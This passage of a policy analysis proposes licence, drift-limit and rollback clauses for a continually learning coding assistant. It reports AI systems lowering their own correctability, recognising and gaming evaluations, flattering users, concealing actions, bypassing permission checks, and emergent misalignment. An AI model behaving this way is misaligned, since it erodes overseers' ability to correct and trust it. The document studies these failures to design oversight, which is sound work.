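So far the training recipe has stayed the same while the weights changed, but some systems can also change the recipe. If the coding assistant rewrote its own reward, chose its own training data or relaxed its own acceptance test, it would no longer be learning by the method the regulator had licensed.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that for such systems a test of current behaviour reveals little about the learner that will produce later versions. They describe a system that learns both from success at its task and from human correction. Over time, it changes its own update rule to give correction less weight. It still performs well and passes familiar tests, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. They want developers to test whether a system can still be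 corrected, as well as how it behaves. For the coding assistant, a tester could train a copy of each version on the same 1,000 corrected answers and measure how much its refusals improved. If the corrections added two percentage points in January but only 0.2 in June, something would be wrong even if the refusal rate was still above 97%.

This is a position paper whose evidence is a small synthetic study, and nobody has shown this loss of correctability in a commercial product. But AI systems already help design training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the targeted faults significantly while largely preserving the models' general abilities. A licence that permanently fixed the training method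 would prevent such improvements, many of which would make the product safer.

A regulator could try to license the process that changes the recipe, but the system might learn to change that process too. There has to be some part that the system can't change. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer. The system may change anything outside this layer if the change passes the test. A change to the layer needs a separate justification, because a certificate issued under the old test doesn't show that the new test is any good. This seems the right boundary for the law too, although a cautious regulator would also want to approve changes to the reward and the data rules.

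### A licence clause for the coding assistant

The clause below combines these points.

> **Illustration 3: a licensed learning procedure.**
>
> (1) The company may release any version of the assistant that it makes by the deposited procedure and that passes the release test. The procedure consists of the rules for selecting feedback, the reward, and the training code with its settings.
>
> (2) An independent laboratory runs the release test on a secret set of requests and tells the company only whether the version passed. To pass, a version must be shown to refuse more than 97% of clearly harmful requests. Over each 84 submissions, including failed and withdrawn ones, the chance of passing any version that does not meet this limit must stay below 5%. The laboratory replaces the set after every 84 submissions.
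>
> (3) The company must obtain approval before changing the deposited procedure, whether a person or an AI system proposed the change. Neither the company nor the assistant may alter the release test.
>
> (4) The company must stop releasing new versions if (a) five versions in a row fail and the fifth also fails on a new set of requests; (b) a full safety test finds that a version does not meet the limit in (2), or finds a serious danger that the release test does not cover; (c) users' requests differ from those in the release test by more than the licence allows; or (d) the company departs from the deposited procedure.
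>
> (5) The licence expires after two years.

Under this clause, the company can continue to update every six hours. Each version answers the same 36,000 requests, and the laboratory reports a pass or a fail. Without an error budget, a year of candidates all just below the limit would lead to about 73 bad releases. With the budget in (2), the expected number is less than one, but the chance of at least one over the year is still about 58%, because the budget renews every 21 days. A drafter who wanted to limit that chance to 5% would need a much larger set of requests or less frequent updates. A second limit, for example on security flaws, would need its own share of the budget.

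The second half of (4)(a) deals with a side effect of reusing test sets. A version that refuses 98% of harmful requests will still fail about one set in eight by chance, and similar later versions will probably fail the same set. With about 17 sets a year, the company could expect this to happen with two of them. Retesting on new requests prevents most of the wrongful suspensions.

The clause gives much less protection against dangers that only the full 21-day test can find. If an update gives the assistant a dangerous habit of this kind just after a full test has begun, only the next full test can find it, so (4)(b) takes effect about 168 updates later. Approving the procedure in advance doesn't shorten that delay.

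Suspension stops the learning, but users keep the last version that passed, so (3) is less of a burden than it might seem. When Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits, Cursor's staff fixed the reward. Under the clause, they would have needed approval first. If that took 21 days, the assistant would have missed 84 updates but continued to work. The delay would do more harm if the version in use were itself dangerous and only a new reward would fix it, so the regulator would need a faster route for urgent repairs.

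The two-year limit in (5) follows a suggestion by Feng and colleagues. They found that their two error-budget policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. As one possible solution, they suggested that human experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. The coding assistant would go through 2,920 updates between reviews. The condition in (4)(d) is harder to rely on, because the code, the feedback and the training logs are on the company's machines, and the laboratory sees only the finished versions.

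## Do limits on the speed or size of updates keep safety tests valid?

An update cap limits how fast or how far a system may change. It is meant to keep the version in use close enough to the last tested snapshot that the test report still describes it. Under the licence in Illustration 3, the coding assistant could move any distance from its starting point as long as each version passed the release test, whereas a cap would limit that distance. Choosing a unit for the cap is difficult because a change that looks small in one unit can still be a large change in behaviour.

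### What a cap can count

| The cap counts | What it measures | How a company could comply but defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per period | How often users get a new version | Save up the learning and release it all at once |
| Training compute | How much calculation goes into the updates | Use a cheaper training method, or move the work into preparing the data |
| Change in the weights | How far the stored numbers have moved | Change the few weights that affect behaviour most |
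| Difference in output from the tested snapshot | How differently the two versions answer the same prompts | Keep the answers stable on the prompts in the test |

A limit on how often a company can release updates is the easiest to write. If the coding assistant's company may release only once a week, it makes 52 releases a year instead of 1,460. But each release can contain everything the assistant would have learned in 28 six-hourly updates, so a report from January may be no more accurate in June than it would be without the limit. The limit does give the company's staff and the regulator a week to notice a problem before the next change, though outsiders would struggle to check that the company complies. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies, and found none whose documentation let a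 reader fully connect a published safety evaluation to the system in use.

Like the EU's threshold for modified models, a compute cap can miss harmful changes because they may need little compute. Suppose each update takes 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the law allows 10<sup>24</sup> between full tests. The company could make 100 updates, but it makes only 84 during one test, so the cap would never stop it. A tighter cap would push the company towards methods that use less compute, such as training an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, while leaving the original weights unchanged.

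To apply a cap on how far the weights move, a tester could square the change in each weight, add up the squares and take the square root. The result is precise but hard to interpret. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with an adapter moved a model's weights about seven times less than training all of them. In safety training on two other models, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that adapters moved the weights more than full training did in most layers. It also matters which weights move. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), training a random selection of weights hardly changed the model's predictions, although the weights moved about as much as in runs that changed the predictions a lot. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that models with identical answers can have different weights and that one of them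 can turn unsafe after a single harmless-looking update, though they don't claim that this is common in practice.

### One release every 21 days

The strictest cap would forbid the company to run any version that hasn't passed the full test, which takes 21 days. If the company submits a version on 1 March, it can release that version and submit the next one on 22 March, which allows about 17 releases a year. If a programmer corrects the assistant on 2 March, the correction can go into the version submitted on 22 March, which reaches users on 12 April, 41 days after the correction. At present, a correction takes hours to reach users. A second laboratory that started its tests halfway through the first one's would allow a release every ten and a half days, but each version would still wait 21 days.

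This rule keeps the tests valid by turning the coding assistant back into an ordinary product, with a new fixed version every three weeks, so users only ever get a version that has passed. A legislature might reasonably want that for some systems, but it would be banning continual learning more than regulating it.

A less burdensome arrangement combines a short test on every update with a full test every 21 days. If the short test takes an hour, the company keeps all 1,460 updates and delays each by an hour. The short test can catch a fall in refusals or a rise in insecure code before users are affected, but not a danger that takes weeks to examine, such as whether the assistant could help an expert attacker through a long project. A system with that kind of danger could stay in use for up to 42 days, as under the licence in Illustration 3.

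How much the short test misses depends on how well its results predict those of the full test. The company could find out by running both on the same versions, but it would get only 17 comparisons a year, and probably very few failures to learn from. Models may also come to recognise a test they face four times a day. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them.

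### How different are the answers?

Of the four units, a difference in output comes closest to what users experience. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a prompt *x* and its possible answers *y*, it is

D(*x*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P<sub>now</sub>(*y* | *x*) × ln [P<sub>now</sub>(*y* | *x*) ÷ P<sub>tested</sub>(*y* | *x*)]

For each answer, the tester divides its probability in the current version by its probability in the tested snapshot and takes the natural logarithm. The tester then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the answer's probability in the current version. If the two versions behave identically, the divergence is zero. Nobody can list every possible answer, so the tester estimates the average by sampling answers from the current version. This estimate requires access to the probabilities that both versions assign to the sampled answers. A cap would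 usually apply to the average of D(*x*) over many prompts.

A small average divergence can hide a dangerous change. Suppose the assistant now always answers a certain kind of prompt with working code for stealing passwords, which the tested snapshot produced about once in 148 attempts. The divergence on that kind of prompt is ln 148, or about 5, which is very large. If one prompt in 10,000 is of this kind and the assistant's behavior on all other prompts stays the same, the average divergence is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005. If programmers send the assistant a million prompts a day, about 100 of them will get the dangerous answer.

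A version that begins its answers with "Sure" 57% of the time instead of 50%, but is otherwise the same, has a divergence of about 0.01 on every prompt. Its average divergence is therefore also about 0.01, twenty times that of the version that steals passwords. A cap of 0.001 on the average would block the harmless version and allow the one that steals passwords.

A drafter could limit the largest divergence on any prompt instead of the average, but the tester would have to include a prompt that produces it. A random sample of 2,000 prompts has only an 18% chance of including a type that occurs once in 10,000, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. Many large divergences would be welcome. For example, an assistant that has learned to use a new software library will confidently give answers that the snapshot almost never gave. Someone has to read the answers to tell welcome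 changes from unwelcome ones.

The direction of the comparison also matters. If the probability of a harmful answer to some prompt rises from 0.01% to 20%, the formula above gives a divergence of 1.34. Swapping the two versions gives only 0.22, because the average then gives most weight to the answers the old version usually gave. A statute that referred only to "the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the versions" would let the company choose the smaller figure.

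A cap on the size of each update would allow more total change than it appears to. When small updates keep pushing behaviour in the same direction, the divergence from the starting point grows roughly with the square of their number. After 84 updates, it is about 7,000 times the divergence of one. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) proves a related result about safety certificates for a model that is still being trained. The range in which the certificate holds can shrink with each update's drift, these losses add up, and the certificate is permanent only if there is no drift. A cap should therefore apply to the total drift since the last full test, for the same reason that a release test should use a fixed baseline.

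### Do small updates have small effects?

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) recounts the best-known counterexample. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, without any comment on the flaws, then asked them general questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, some of them about harming people, roughly 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did so in 4.7% of its coherent answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

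Later work produced the same effect with much smaller changes to the weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. An adapter's rank determines how many numbers training can adjust. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, a rank-1 adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers, whereas full training can adjust all 25 million.

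Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a smaller adapter is safer. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 insecure examples, using adapters of different ranks and, separately, adjusting all the weights.

| Training method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Adapter, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | 0.3% |

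The smallest adapter did the most harm, even though it moved the model's internal activity by only 88 units, compared with about 154 for full training. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to the adapter having too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already had. This is a problem for drafters, because a cap on compute or on the number of adjusted weights would steer companies towards the method that did worst here.

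This pattern doesn't always hold. With two smaller Qwen models, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% whatever the rank. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice instead of code, it gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time. So a drafter can't just reverse the rule and require larger updates.

Drake and Eberstadt also tried something close to a weight cap by adding a penalty to full training for moving the weights away from their starting values. As they raised the penalty, the rate of insecure coding, which the data was teaching, fell from 9.9% to zero. Broad misalignment was near zero even without the penalty and never exceeded 1.12%, so the test can't show whether a weight cap would reduce broad misalignment where it does occur. The test does show that such a cap can stop a model from learning its task.

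The effect also appears in larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, so a short test might still miss a case like this.

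The best reason for calm is that these experiments used deliberately bad training data. Drake and Eberstadt cite an earlier study that trained GPT-4o on a mix of correct and incorrect examples. Misalignment appeared only when about 75% of the code examples were incorrect, though for health advice about 25% was enough. Programmers mostly accept code that works, so an ordinary six-hourly update seems unlikely to cause such a dramatic change. But the share of bad examples is not a complete guide to the risk. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of training data can depend on what a developer mixes it with.

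Almost all of this evidence also concerns a single round of training. Gong and colleagues treat it as an open question whether protections in one version survive a long series of varied updates. The experiments justify rejecting update size as a measure of safety, but they don't show how often small updates from ordinary users reduce safety.

### Drift bounds and automatic re-testing

Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes drift bounds, which would require a released model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers evaluated. Moving too far would automatically trigger a new evaluation. This is a better design than testing on a fixed schedule, because a company whose system barely changes would rarely have to stop for tests. But Barez doesn't specify the distance and acknowledges that the idea is not fully developed.

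Barez also suggests checking after each batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe an early version of such a check in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Before training, they identified seven directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. During training, they regularly gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its activity had moved along each direction. A program then estimated how often the model would give misaligned answers and raised an alarm if the estimate was above 6%.

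They tested this on 468 saved versions of four open models, each with seven to nine billion weights and trained on 1,000 examples at a time. The check missed four of the 217 versions that were actually above 6%, or 1.8%. A check based only on the overall size of the weight change missed 109, or 50.2%, which is strong evidence against capping updates by that measure. Measuring the weight change separately in each layer reduced the misses to 17.1%. The distance that internal activity moved was also misleading on its own. In two of the models, training on harmless advice moved the activity 72% and 65% as far as training on dangerous advice, but produced almost no misaligned answers.

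This is promising for a company that updates every six hours, since 115 prompts take very little time to run, but the check isn't yet good enough to replace a test. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it without recalibration to models in which they had trained all the weights, it missed about 22% of dangerous versions. It also failed on models that started out misaligned. It usually gave a warning only after the behaviour had changed, so it is mainly useful for deciding which versions need a closer look.

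A legal limit on such a measure could also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt trained a smaller Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering its internal activity away from the direction associated with misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, apparently because the training overcompensated. A regulator should therefore treat an internal measure as a warning sign and forbid companies from training models to satisfy it.

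### Waiting periods in company policies

AI companies' own promises about when to repeat their safety tests are the nearest precedent for a cap on updates. Anthropic released the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In it, the company promised new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and every three months to account for other improvements. By 2025 the three-month interval had become six months. Under the policy at that time, Anthropic could deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the danger thresholds, or if the company had put stronger safeguards in place and assessed the model again.

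The current policy has replaced those intervals with a looser arrangement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Between reports, the company publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A run of small gains can eventually trigger an analysis, because the new model isn't compared only with its predecessor. But a model that had only stopped refusing harmful requests wouldn't trigger one, because it would not be more capable. The coding assistant would go through 365 to 730 updates between reports, and the policy doesn't limit how much it could change in that time.

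In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on using AI models to build better ones, though not on learning from users. The limit is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where AI models build better and better AI models. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, explains that the purpose is to give risk prevention time to keep up with capabilities.

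A cap on learning in use has the same purpose as Amodei's wait, but it would restrict changes to a released product, whatever the product's strength. Amodei's wait would begin when a much stronger model appears, and would restrict what the developer does with that model. The coding assistant could make 240 to 360 updates in 60 to 90 days without any of them making it much stronger.

The two kinds of rule would overlap if the company's engineers used the coding assistant to write its own training code. Each version would then help build the next one six hours later. If the law required comparing each version only with the one before it, no version would be judged much stronger and the wait would never begin. To cover this case, a drafter would have to require comparing each version with the last one that had completed the wait.

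The length of the wait also matters. Sixty days is enough time to run two full tests of the coding assistant, one after the other, while fourteen days is too short for one.

### Security fixes and emergencies

Any cap that delays harmful updates also delays repairs. Suppose a researcher finds on 2 March that a certain comment in a program makes the coding assistant write code that leaks passwords, and the company's engineers have a fix by that evening. If every version must be tested before it runs, and the laboratory is busy with another version until 22 March, the fix reaches users on 12 April. Even if the laboratory drops its other work, the fix doesn't reach them until 23 March. Attackers who hear of the flaw have at least three weeks to use it.

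Slower releases can also make faults harder to trace, because engineers have more feedback to search in each update. A release that combines three weeks of feedback contains 84 times as much as one that covers six hours.

These drawbacks justify an emergency exception, but it must be narrow, since a company could avoid the rule by describing almost any update as a fix. Retraining to repair one flaw can also change unrelated behavior, as the experiments on insecure code show. Where possible, the company should first try a fix that leaves the weights unchanged, such as a filter that removes the dangerous comment, because a reviewer can read a filter and switch it off. The clause below combines a narrow emergency exception with a drift bound.

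> **Illustration 4: a drift limit with automatic re-testing.**
>
> (1) An independent laboratory compares each new version with the snapshot that last passed the full test, using 30,000 secret prompts. The company may release the version only if (a) its average output divergence from that snapshot is at most 0.01, and (b) the laboratory's reviewers find no dangerous answer among the prompts where the divergence is above 1.
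>
> (2) If a version exceeds the limit in (1)(a), the company must stop releasing new versions and submit the version in use for a full test. Users keep that version during the test. If it passes, it becomes the new snapshot.
>
> (3) The company must submit a version for a full test at least every 90 days, even if no version has exceeded the limit.
>
> (4) The company may release an urgent repair without meeting (1) or (2) if the repair fixes a specific and serious flaw, no adequate repair outside the weights is available, and the new version passes the short test. The company must tell the regulator within 24 hours and submit the version for a full test at once. This permission ends after 30 days unless the version has passed the full test.

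If the coding assistant typically reached the limit after ten days, it would make 40 updates and then wait 21 days for the full test. That comes to about 470 updates a year, roughly a third of the current number. If it reached the limit after two days, it would make about 127 updates a year. The full test needs fixed pass marks, or a slow decline could continue from one snapshot to the next.

The figure of 0.01 is invented, and nobody has established what level of divergence is safe. The change in how often the assistant says "Sure" would use up almost the entire allowance. A better figure could come from letting a copy of the assistant learn in a closed test environment before release and observing how its behaviour changes, along the lines Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend. The regulator could then set the limit at a level where the copy's full test results had stayed the same. That limit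 would still be an estimate, because the copy would learn from simulated users, and real users may teach the assistant something else.

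## What would a duty to restore an earlier version require?

Change plans, procedure licences and update caps are all meant to keep bad versions from reaching users, but each will sometimes fail. A rollback duty prepares for those failures by requiring the company to be able to restore an earlier version. The drafter has to decide what the company saves, how often and for how long, which events require a restoration, who may order one, how fast it must happen, and how often the company must rehearse it.

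### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering update

OpenAI restored an earlier version of ChatGPT's model in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

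- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults.
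- **Tuesday 29 April:** Free users had the old version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't identify flattery as the problem. The company went with the good results. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A rollback duty triggered only by a failed test would therefore not have applied.

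OpenAI restored the earlier model but does not mention changing the memories ChatGPT had stored about users in the meantime, although the company had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases.

The rollback was quick partly because flattery is easy to notice, and partly because OpenAI already knew the previous version well. The coding assistant's company would often have neither advantage. Users rarely report harmful answers they asked for. The assistant would also go through 20 versions in the same five days, so the version before the latest would probably have almost the same fault.

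Withholding a new version is easier than restoring an earlier one after release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking permission. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had used its deception tests more to follow progress than to block releases, and it promised afterwards to change that. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it had nothing to restore because users still had GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

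### What existing rules require

The EU's AI Act requires companies to deal with a faulty high-risk system but lets them choose how. Under *Article 20* (European Commission online edition), a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the businesses that use the system. If a national authority finds the breach, *Article 79* requires it to order corrective action within at most 15 working days, normally three weeks, during which the coding assistant would be updated 84 times. *Article 82* lets the authority require action even when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This power would suit a fault that nobody thought to write a rule against, such as GPT-4o's, though ChatGPT is not generally a high-risk system.

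Article 20 doesn't require the provider to keep an earlier version. A provider without one can comply by switching the system off, which protects the public but leaves customers without the system. A provider that isn't sure about a fault may hesitate to switch the system off, and would have less reason to wait if it could restore an earlier version.

No AI statute seems to expressly require snapshots, though some less-studied national law might. The nearest rule is in a technical standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It calls for recovery plans that let an operator restore a "known good state" after an attack on a model, AI News reports. A standard binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it. The plans are also for attacks, so they might not cover a fault that the model learned from ordinary users.

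UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish text of UN Regulation 156, sets an explicit restoration rule for cars and other vehicles that can receive software updates. If a wireless update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able either to restore the previous version or to enter a safe state, in which it operates without excessive risk. The vehicle may start an update only if it has enough power to finish, including power for a possible recovery. The manufacturer must also record the software versions before and after each update, with checksums or similar data that reveal any alteration.

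The rule most naturally covers an installation that goes wrong. If a brake update installs perfectly but lengthens the stopping distance, the installation hasn't failed or been interrupted, so the manufacturer has to deal with the problem under other rules. Most of the coding assistant's bad updates would be of this kind. But two features of the rule are worth copying. It offers a safe state when no good version exists, and it requires the vehicle to have enough power for recovery before an update starts. The regulation has since gained another series of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend the Interpretation Document for UN R156* (2026) would update the official guidance to match.

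### What should a snapshot contain?

If a company saves only the weights, it may restore them and still have the fault. Gong and colleagues write the state of a self-improving system at time *t* as

S<sub>t</sub> = (B<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>)

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the weights, A<sub>t</sub> is what the agent keeps for reuse, such as memories, skills, tools and workflows, and B<sub>t</sub> is the hardware and basic software it runs on. A statute should also name instructions and filters, because companies often change them separately. Suppose the coding assistant learns through its weights and also keeps notes and reusable scripts.

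| Part of the state | How a fault could survive if the company restored only the weights |
|---|---|
| Memories | A false note records that a user may change the live database |
| Skills and workflows | A saved repair script skips a permission check |
| Instructions | A recent rewording tells the assistant to avoid refusals |
| Tools and permissions | The assistant can still run commands that it couldn't run before |
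| Filters | A loosened filter still lets dangerous code through |
| Running software | The old weights work differently, or not at all, on the new servers |

Gong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coding agent that gets a repair to work by bypassing a permission check. The agent saves the trick as a skill, scores well with it and uses it in later tasks. If developers then train a model on records of those tasks, its weights may pick up the same habit. Deleting the original session leaves the skill in place, and deleting the skill as well leaves the habit in the weights. Restoring only the weights isn't enough either, because the restored model would use the saved skill and produce new sessions, and training on those would bring the habit back.

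This example is invented, but Gong and colleagues cite experiments that support parts of it. In one, false memories of having permission led agents to take unauthorised actions. In another, hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model survived later safety training. The second result is a good reason to restore a snapshot from before the fault instead of trying to train the fault away.

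Gong and colleagues also propose a way to test how much of a fault persists. The tester starts from a saved baseline, feeds the system a bad input and lets it keep learning. The tester then removes the input but keeps everything the system has learned since, and measures how much of the bad behaviour remains. After a repair or rollback, the tester lets learning resume and checks whether the fault returns and whether useful skills have survived.

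Restoring everything would erase weeks of users' harmless notes along with the bad skill. A company could instead remove only what came from the bad source, if it had recorded where each memory and skill came from and what depended on it. Those records become unreliable when an agent rewrites or merges its notes, so full restoration seems the safer default. Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests requiring companies to log what a model learns in use and to separate the parts that learn from those that hold its safety behaviour. If all the coding assistant's learning went into an adapter, the company could undo it by removing the adapter.

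### A restoration clause for the coding assistant

> **Illustration 5: a duty to restore an earlier version.**
>
> (1) Before each release, the company must save a snapshot of the whole assistant: its weights, stored memories and skills, instructions, tools and permissions, filters, and the software needed to run them.
>
> (2) The company must keep each snapshot for 90 days, or for two years if it has passed the full test.
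>
> (3) The company must restore the latest snapshot that passed the full test if (a) any test finds a serious danger or a breach of an outcome limit, and the current version may still have that fault; (b) the company has reason to believe that the current version is causing serious harm; or (c) the regulator orders it. An appeal does not delay the restoration.
>
> (4) The company must take interim measures, such as switching off a tool, within four hours and complete the restoration within 24 hours.
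>
> (5) The company must apply to the restored version all later security fixes outside the weights and all later erasures of personal data, and then run the short test. If the restored version fails, the company must restore an earlier one or switch the assistant off.
>
> (6) The company may not resume learning until it has found the cause of the fault and shown, on a copy that keeps learning, that the fault does not return.
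>
> (7) Every three months, the company must restore a snapshot chosen by the regulator in a test environment within 24 hours.

Suppose the full test of the 1 March snapshot finds no problem, but the test of the 22 March snapshot finds that the assistant will now help build malware if the user spreads the work over a long project. The report on the second test arrives at noon on 12 April. The company switches off the assistant's ability to work on long projects that afternoon, and by noon on 13 April everyone is using the 1 March version again.

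The assistant has lost 168 updates, or 42 days of learning. If the company needs another 21 days to find the cause and test a copy, it misses 84 more, bringing the total to about 17% of a year's updates. Many users might hardly notice, since Cursor's retraining made edits last only about 2% more often, but a programmer who relies on a software library published in March would notice at once.

The company could lose fewer updates by finding out when the fault appeared. It was present by 22 March, so it arose in one of the first 84 updates. The company could test the version halfway through those updates, then the version halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. Seven tests are enough, provided the fault never disappeared after it arose. If it first appeared in update 72, on 19 March, the company could go back to update 71 and lose 97 updates instead of 168. That version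 has never had a full test, however, so users would have to wait 21 days for it.

This search is the main reason for saving every version. If the assistant has a trillion weights of two bytes each, the weights in one snapshot take up two terabytes. With four retrainings a day, the weights saved over 90 days take up 720 terabytes, which is a modest amount of storage for a company that can retrain a model of this size that often.

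The standard for the trigger in (3)(b) comes from Article 20. By the Sunday, OpenAI had reason to believe that its update was harmful, even though no test had failed. But it could have argued that flattery isn't a *serious* harm, which is why the regulator also needs the power to order a restoration. The 24 hours in (4) match what OpenAI needed for the rollback itself, on a much larger product and apparently without a legal deadline. Rehearsals would show whether the company can also meet that limit with a snapshot that is two months old and was built for servers it has since replaced.

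Condition (6) prevents an endless cycle of rollbacks. In the slow decline described earlier, the assistant's refusal rate falls below a 97% floor on the 26th day. If the company restored the first version and let it learn in the same way, the company would have to roll it back about 14 times a year. Replaying the old feedback wouldn't help either, since that feedback may have caused the fault.

### When no good version exists

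Some faults are so old or so gradual that every stored snapshot has them. If the assistant had the malware problem at release but testers only learn to look for it two years later, (3) would make the company restore an equally dangerous version. The short test in (5) might miss the problem, so the company should also run whatever test revealed it. If no snapshot passes, the company has to switch the assistant off or limit it to tasks where the fault does no harm, much as a vehicle enters a safe state.

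An old snapshot may also have security holes that the company has since closed. A filter that removes a dangerous comment from users' code is easy to add to an old version, so (5) requires the company to carry such fixes forward. But if the company used retraining to stop the model from writing code that leaks passwords, the restored version would write such code again, and the company would have to find a filter to prevent this before restoring it. Nobody will have run the old weights with the new filters before, and the short test gives only limited assurance about how they work together.

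### Snapshots and the erasure of personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data. Suppose a programmer uses the coding assistant throughout March and asks for erasure on 1 April. The company deletes the programmer's notes from the live system, but the March snapshots still hold them. If the company restores one of those snapshots in May, the notes will be back in the live system.

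For notes, the solution is fairly simple. The company keeps a list of erasures that identifies records without repeating their content, and applies it before a restored version goes live. It should also apply the list to the stored snapshots where it can, because erasure isn't complete while a readable copy remains.

Personal data is harder to erase from a model's weights, where one person's influence is as difficult to remove as a bad lesson. The model may reveal personal details from its training data, and ETSI's standard defines an attack of this kind, model inversion, in which someone infers sensitive information about the data from the model's output. Restoring old weights adds little to the problem if the current ones learned from the same data, but if the company has since retrained the model without that data, the rollback would undo the erasure.

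The right to erasure has an exception for data that a company must process to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU or member-state law. A European snapshot duty could therefore justify keeping old weights for a limited time, but a Californian one would not. The justification is stronger for keeping them for 90 days than for two years. A drafter could help by limiting the use of stored snapshots to restoration and investigation, and by requiring the company to remove personal details from feedback before training.

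### Copies and harm beyond the company's reach

A rollback works best when everyone uses the model on the company's own machines. After the GPT-4o episode, the Marketing AI Institute quoted a warning that nobody can roll back an open-source model, because users already have their own copies. The company can publish an older version and ask people to switch, but it can't make them. A statute could require the company to keep a list of business customers who run private copies and to have a contractual right to replace the model. UN Regulation 156 similarly requires manufacturers to be able to identify the vehicles that need an update.

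Other developers may also have trained models on the assistant's output. Gong and colleagues recommend tracing these models and testing or isolating them. They warn that a similar fault in two models doesn't prove that one got it from the other, since both may have learned it from the same source.

Restoring an earlier version does not repair the damage already done. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 coding tasks a day, and for 42 days it introduces a serious security flaw in 5% of them instead of 2%. Customers then have about 126,000 extra flawed pieces of code, which stay in place after the company restores the old version. The company should have to tell customers which dates and tasks were affected, which it can do only if it has recorded which version made each edit.

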